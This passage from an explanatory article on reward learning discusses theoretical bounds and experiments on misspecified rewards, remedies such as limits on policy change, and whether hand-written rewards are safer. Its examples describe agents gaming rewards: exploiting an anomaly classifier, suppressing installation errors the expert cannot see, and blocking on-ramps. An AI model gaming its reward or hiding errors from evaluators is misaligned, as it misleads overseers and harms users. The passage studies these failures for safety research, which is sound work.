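$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\text{apparent gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. With a correlation of 0.9 and an apparent gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.14 if $\chi^2$ is 4. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the formula guarantees no gain at all.

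Developers of language models usually limit changes in the policy's actions instead, which can be too weak for longer tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Policies trained with a limit on changes in actions did no better than the base policy, while those trained with a limit on changes in states and actions together came close to policies trained on the true reward.

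The agent can also exploit errors in the limit on unfamiliar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such behaviour and subtracted its estimate from the reward, but the agent exploited the classifier too, and the results got worse. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar classifier successfully, perhaps because they kept retraining it as the policy changed.

A designer also has to decide how much departure to allow. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the greatest possible gain in true reward is

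$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the permitted departure, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more departure brings only risk. The logarithm grows very slowly: with $p = 1$, going from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. The square-root-of-logarithm pattern fitted their language-model experiments closely, but a larger reward model supplied the answers, so human answers might follow a different curve.

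Stopping training early is a simpler limit, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a cautious stopping rule loses some true reward. No such limit fully solves the drawer problem, because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the increase.

Of these remedies, only showing the expert more information helps when her answers are wrong. OpenAI added thick white lines to the grasping scene so that people could judge depth, which fixed that problem. However, the designer has to know what information is missing, and each addition gives the expert more to check.

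Alternatively, the learner could account for what the expert can't see. Lang and colleagues tested a method that does this in four small simulations, giving it exact knowledge of the expert's beliefs. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The standard method never found it. Even exact knowledge of the expert's beliefs isn't always enough. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the expert whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the expert values the two cases separately.

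### Would a hand-written reward be safer?

Hand-written rewards have exploitable errors too, as the driving rewards showed, and some of the theory makes no distinction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study any fixed reward for outcomes, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a reward does worse than one acting at random, unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The minimum is

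$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\bigl(V^\dagger \,\Vert\, V_{\text{arb}}\bigr)$$

bits. Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome, $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average reward, and $V_{\text{arb}}$ is slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. $D$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with these probabilities. If the three values are one in a million, 0.5 and 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or at least 2.3 million comparisons.

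The result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of others, so it leaves out much of what makes learning from examples possible. It also concerns agents far more capable than a robot crossing a room. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation of an imperfect reward can still be useful, and they suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the agent is in use.

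Few experiments compare learned and hand-written rewards directly, and their results are mixed. In the drawer task, the simulator's measure of success was clearly safer than Robometer's score, but only because someone could define success as opening the right drawer by 54 millimetres. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena with two blocks, people's judgements worked better than the hand-written reward, which the agent exploited. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip, and it produced a less elegant backflip than under an hour of comparisons did, though elegance is weak evidence of safety. Laidlaw and colleagues saw agents exploit both kinds of reward, but on different tasks. None of these experiments was a fair test, which would give engineers and experts the same hard-to-specify task and equal time, then measure the harm independently.

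Hand-written and learned rewards tend to fail in different ways, so the safer choice depends on the task. OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward fits on one line, and an engineer can read and correct it. The error in the learned feeding reward was hidden in a neural network that passed its tests. Such hidden errors make a learned reward more dangerous when a designer can measure success directly or when the harm is hard to see. But designers also leave things out of hand-written rewards. In a traffic simulation described by Laidlaw and colleagues, the hand-written reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. A person comparing recordings would probably have rejected this immediately if the recordings showed the ramps.
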